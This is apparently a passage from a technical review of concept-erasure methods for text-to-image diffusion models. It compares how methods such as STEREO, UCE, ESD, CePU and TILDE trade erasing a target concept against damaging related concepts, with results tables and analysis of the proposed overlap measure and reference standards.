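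AdvUnlearn's results don't fit $L=0.0035$ either. It erased cats completely, both when the prompt named them and when it only described their usual setting. The bound then requires a displacement of at least 220 for the cat's neighbours, but the measured displacement was 110.5. $L$ would have to be about 0.0070 to allow this, which lowers the bound for the horse to 116, half of STEREO's displacement. The definition permits a different $L$ for each edited model, but then nobody can compute the bound before making the edit.

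Wang and colleagues also estimated $L$ independently, by changing the original model's prompts and comparing the shift in its activations with the change in its images. They got 0.174 for averaged activations in the middle of the U-Net, where all distances are much smaller. With that value, the bound for the horse is about 4.7. STEREO moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer at that layer by about 9.0. This is consistent with the bound, but the bound is only about half the measured shift, so it can't show that STEREO's damage was unavoidable.

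### Thirteen methods on five targets

The experiment itself doesn't depend on the proof. Wang and colleagues erased each of the five targets separately and generated pictures from four kinds of prompts:

- Direct prompts name the target.
- Indirect prompts describe its usual setting without naming it, with words such as "jockey" and "racetrack" taken from captions in the LAION training data.
- Neighbour prompts name a related concept.
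- Control prompts name something unrelated, such as a cactus or a jellyfish.

CLIP then assigned each picture one of 65 names. Neighbour preservation is the share of neighbours recognised after erasure, divided by the share recognised before it.

The table averages results over the five targets, except for SAeUron, whose published features don't cover castles. Among the less familiar methods, TRUST (from *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*) trains only neurons associated with the target, and CPE trains small added gates with a loss that discourages changes to other concepts.

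| Method | Target erased | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
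| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method both erases more than 90 percent of targets and preserves more than 80 percent of neighbours. TRUST comes closest. The damage falls mostly on neighbours, since twelve of the thirteen methods preserve at least 85 percent of unrelated concepts. CPE and AdvUnlearn would appear nearly harmless in a test with only unrelated concepts.

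The two limits are round numbers that the theorem doesn't predict, and individual targets can pass both. SEOT and AdvUnlearn do so for the castle. (STEREO's erasure figure should probably be 98.5 percent, which is the average of the paper's results for the separate targets.)

CPE erases about as much as STEREO and preserves four times as many neighbours, so the table doesn't suggest that strong erasure requires as much damage as STEREO causes. On indirect prompts, the target reappears in 0.5 percent of Safe Latent Diffusion's pictures and 3.5 percent of STEREO's. STEREO may still do better against attacks that search for new text vectors, which this study didn't include.

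Wang and colleagues also tested each method at only one setting. They ran UCE without a list of concepts to preserve, ESD with 200 training steps instead of the usual thousand, and Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum strength. Other settings could change the ranking considerably.

### Does more overlap mean more damage?

STEREO's neighbour preservation falls as $\kappa$ rises, from 31.96 percent for the castle ($\kappa=0.27$) to 27.60 for the cat, 14.71 for the horse, 13.75 for the bear and 1.81 for the dog ($\kappa=0.89$). AdvUnlearn's falls in the same order, from 83.1 to 63.1 percent. Both methods erased at least 93 percent of every target, so differences in erasure strength explain little of the decline.

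But many of these neighbours are examples of the target, including all five for "dog". A model that still draws labradors and beagles hasn't really forgotten dogs, so STEREO's 1.81 percent could equally count as a success. EraseBench treats "kitten" as a paraphrase that should disappear along with "cat", while Wang and colleagues count its loss as damage.

This could also explain the trend. One of the cat's five neighbours is a domestic cat, four of the horse's seven are horses, four of the bear's five are bears, and all of the dog's are dogs. The share of neighbours that are the target animal rises in the same order as $\kappa$, so a high $\kappa$ may partly mean that more of the neighbours are the target itself.

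Wang and colleagues later added five targets with intermediate overlap, from snakes ($\kappa=0.37$) to cars ($\kappa=0.83$), and tested four methods on them. Average neighbour preservation fell from 65.0 percent for snakes to 58.8 percent for cars. Preservation varied much more between methods. For cars, it ranged from 16.0 percent with STEREO to 78.7 percent with EraseDiff, although EraseDiff erased only 47.4 percent of the cars.

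Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between $\kappa$ and preservation is about −0.8 for STEREO but only −0.15 for ESD. ESD preserved the dog's neighbours best of all (93.5 percent), despite the dog's high $\kappa$, but it erased only 75 percent of the dogs. So $\kappa$ seems to predict damage reasonably well for very aggressive methods but poorly for gentler ones.

### SDXL, FLUX and unsafe concepts

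On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, on three targets.

| Target on SDXL | Estimated $\kappa$ | Target erased | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

Preservation again falls as $\kappa$ rises, but three targets are weak evidence. The cat and the castle both pass the limits of 90 and 80 percent. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no published result for a single target with $\kappa$ above 0.37 passed both. The castle's $\kappa$ rose from 0.27 to 0.72 between the two models, so an estimate from one model doesn't carry over to another.

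FLUX has no separate cross-attention layer to measure. A substitute based on its joint attention gave values close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so the link between $\kappa$ and damage remains untested on FLUX. ESD erased 78 to 85 percent of the dogs, cats and castles there, but preserved only 36 to 41 percent of their neighbours, compared with at least 95 percent of unrelated concepts. The ESD versions for the three models train different layers, so the architecture may not be the only cause of this damage.

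This result also complicates the explanation based on text vectors. Wang and colleagues found no overlap for any of the five targets in the vectors from T5, one of FLUX's text encoders. Yet erasure damaged the neighbours far more than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Much of the interference on FLUX may therefore arise inside the image network.

All the targets in the study are objects. Wang and colleagues list artistic styles, identities and harmful content as untested, so the study doesn't estimate $\kappa$ for nudity. The formal definition gives a $\kappa$ of 1, because every picture of a nude person shows a person, so the region for "person" contains the whole region for nudity. This value isn't informative, because under the assumption behind step 4, every prompt about anything else would then fall in the nudity region. A useful measure for nudity would have to count the ordinary prompts about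 people whose activations are close to those for nudity.

### Curves instead of points

Most erasure methods have a setting that controls their strength. Running each method at several strengths gives a curve, so researchers can compare methods at the same level of erasure.

*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) describes CePU, a method for erasing concepts from few-step distilled models, which generate a picture in about two to eight denoising steps instead of fifty or more. CePU trains the model on pairs of pictures, one that shows the concept to be erased and one that doesn't. To make a pair, the program generates a picture with the concept, adds a moderate amount of noise, and then removes the noise using a harmless prompt.

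The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(\Delta^{+}-\Delta^{-})\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{ret}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta^+$ belongs to the harmless picture and $\Delta^-$ to the one with the target. To compute each $\Delta$, the program adds two slightly different amounts of noise to the picture and lets the model predict the finished picture from both. It measures the squared difference between the predictions and subtracts the same quantity for the original model. Training makes the predictions agree better for the harmless picture and worse for the other. The term $\mathcal L_{ret}$ keeps predictions for harmless prompts close to the original's.

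A larger $\beta$ keeps the edited model closer to the original, partly because Patel and colleagues lower the learning rate as they raise $\beta$. A larger $\lambda$ also protects other pictures but weakens the erasure.

The effect is easiest to see with DPO, an older method that CePU modifies. The table shows the results after Patel and colleagues erased Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a few-step model based on Stable Diffusion. A celebrity detector checked pictures of Jolie and four other actors.

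| Setting | Jolie recognised | Other actors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| DPO, $\beta=1000$ | 57.8% | 66.0% |
| DPO, $\beta=500$ | 26.6% | 60.2% |
| DPO, $\beta=250$ | 0% | 8.6% |

The damage from DPO ranges from slight to severe depending on $\beta$. Lowering recognition of Jolie from 60.9 to 26.6 percent reduced recognition of the other actors by about 8 points, and removing her completely reduced it by another 52. Wang and colleagues' bound is linear in $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't predict this sharp increase. Recognition can't fall below zero, so the last setting may have been stronger than necessary, and a $\beta$ between 250 and 500 might remove Jolie with less damage.

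Like DPO, CePU reduced recognition of Jolie to zero, but it kept the other actors recognisable in 55.1 percent of pictures, a clear improvement over DPO. The advantage was less clear on an older version of the model, where CePU left Jolie recognisable in 18.8 percent of pictures and the other actors in 49.6 percent.

The paper's curves measure preservation by how little the images for harmless prompts change, so they don't show the effect on concepts closely related to the target. Patel and colleagues also used the I2P test prompts to help choose $\lambda$, which may make CePU's results for nudity look better than they should.

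A separate test does cover close relatives. CePU erased the German shepherd completely, and average recognition of five similar breeds fell only from 79.0 to 77.8 percent. The Norwegian elkhound lost the most, falling from 61.8 to 57.8 percent. This result would easily pass the limits that none of the thirteen methods passed on average, and so would FADE's earlier results for dogs, flowers and birds. Both methods trained on the neighbours in the test, and their test prompts named the target directly. High erasure and high preservation are therefore possible together when the neighbours are listed for training and the prompts are ordinary. It is much less certain that this also works for unlisted neighbours and for prompts written to defeat the erasure.

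### Which model to compare with

Under nearly all these measures, the ideal model would match the original on everything except the target. *TILDE* (July 2026) proposes a different standard, a model trained from scratch without any pictures of the target.

A change can count as damage under one standard but not the other. A model trained without pictures of horses might draw donkeys worse than the original does, because the original learned partly from horses how to draw hooves and manes. Under the new standard, some of the decline in donkey pictures after erasing horses would then be correct. The difference between the standards could be large for nudity, because filtering nude pictures out of the training data can make a model worse at drawing people in general, as with Stable Diffusion 2. A model edited to match such a reference would have to get worse too.

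The new standard makes sense if the aim is to undo the use of certain data, for example after a copyright or privacy claim. A company that wants to stop its model from drawing nudity while keeping everything else as good as possible has less reason to use it. The standard is also expensive to apply, because it requires training the reference model from scratch.

The method in *TILDE* doesn't train towards such a model directly. It starts from the original model's distribution of pictures $x$ for each prompt $y$ and lowers the probability of those that show the target:

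$$p^*(x|y)\;\propto\;p_{orig}(x|y)\,e^{-E(x)}$$

The penalty $E(x)$ is zero when the picture's CLIP similarity to the target is below a threshold $\tau$, and grows rapidly above it. Of all distributions that reduce the expected penalty to a given level, the one closest to the original has this form.

Suppose the prompt "an animal in a field" produces 20 percent horses, 10 percent donkeys and 70 percent cows. If the penalty removes all the horses, 12.5 percent of the images will be donkeys and 87.5 percent cows, so there are still seven cows for every donkey. Nobody has to choose a replacement concept. But for the prompt "a horse", nearly all the images are horses, and the formula scales up the rare failures that remain.

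If every picture for a donkey prompt has zero penalty, the model's output for that prompt doesn't change. In principle, then, a model can stop drawing horses and still draw donkeys as before, much like the program with the perfect detector. The method's target is therefore the original model's donkeys, although the proposed standard is a model that might draw them differently.

In practice, the fine-tuned network only approximates this distribution. The method erased objects from 97 percent of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and related objects were recognised in 72 percent. For characters, the figures were 99 and 64 percent, although the paper describes objects as the harder case.

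With a threshold of $\tau=0.22$, the method removed Pikachu from 99 percent of pictures and kept related characters recognisable in 76 percent. Without a threshold, it removed Pikachu from every picture but kept related characters recognisable in only 8 percent. The same method can therefore erase the same target almost equally well while doing very different amounts of damage.

To compare an edited model with one trained without the target, *TILDE* uses a distance called FADE, which has nothing to do with the erasure method of that name:

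$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x|y)}{p_u(x|y)}\right]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x|y)}{p_r(x|y)}\right]$$

Here $p_r$ is the reference model and $p_u$ is the edited one. The distance is zero only if the two produce every picture with the same probability.

| Method | Style erased | Related styles recognised | General concepts recognised | FADE distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
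| TILDE | 88% | 76% | 84% | 130 |
| UCE | 29% | 93% | 87% | 138 |
| Scissorhands | 80% | 17% | 30% | 150 |
| Concept Ablation | 86% | 72% | 87% | 152 |
| ESD-x | 70% | 71% | 82% | 200 |
| MACE | 100% | 3% | 1% | 67,370 |

UCE has the second-best distance, although its model still draws the erased style in 71 percent of pictures, which a model that had never seen the style shouldn't do. Scissorhands comes third, although it can no longer draw most ordinary concepts. It scores slightly better than Concept Ablation, which erases more and preserves far more. A method can therefore score well on the distance, as measured here, even if it fails to erase the concept or severely damages others.
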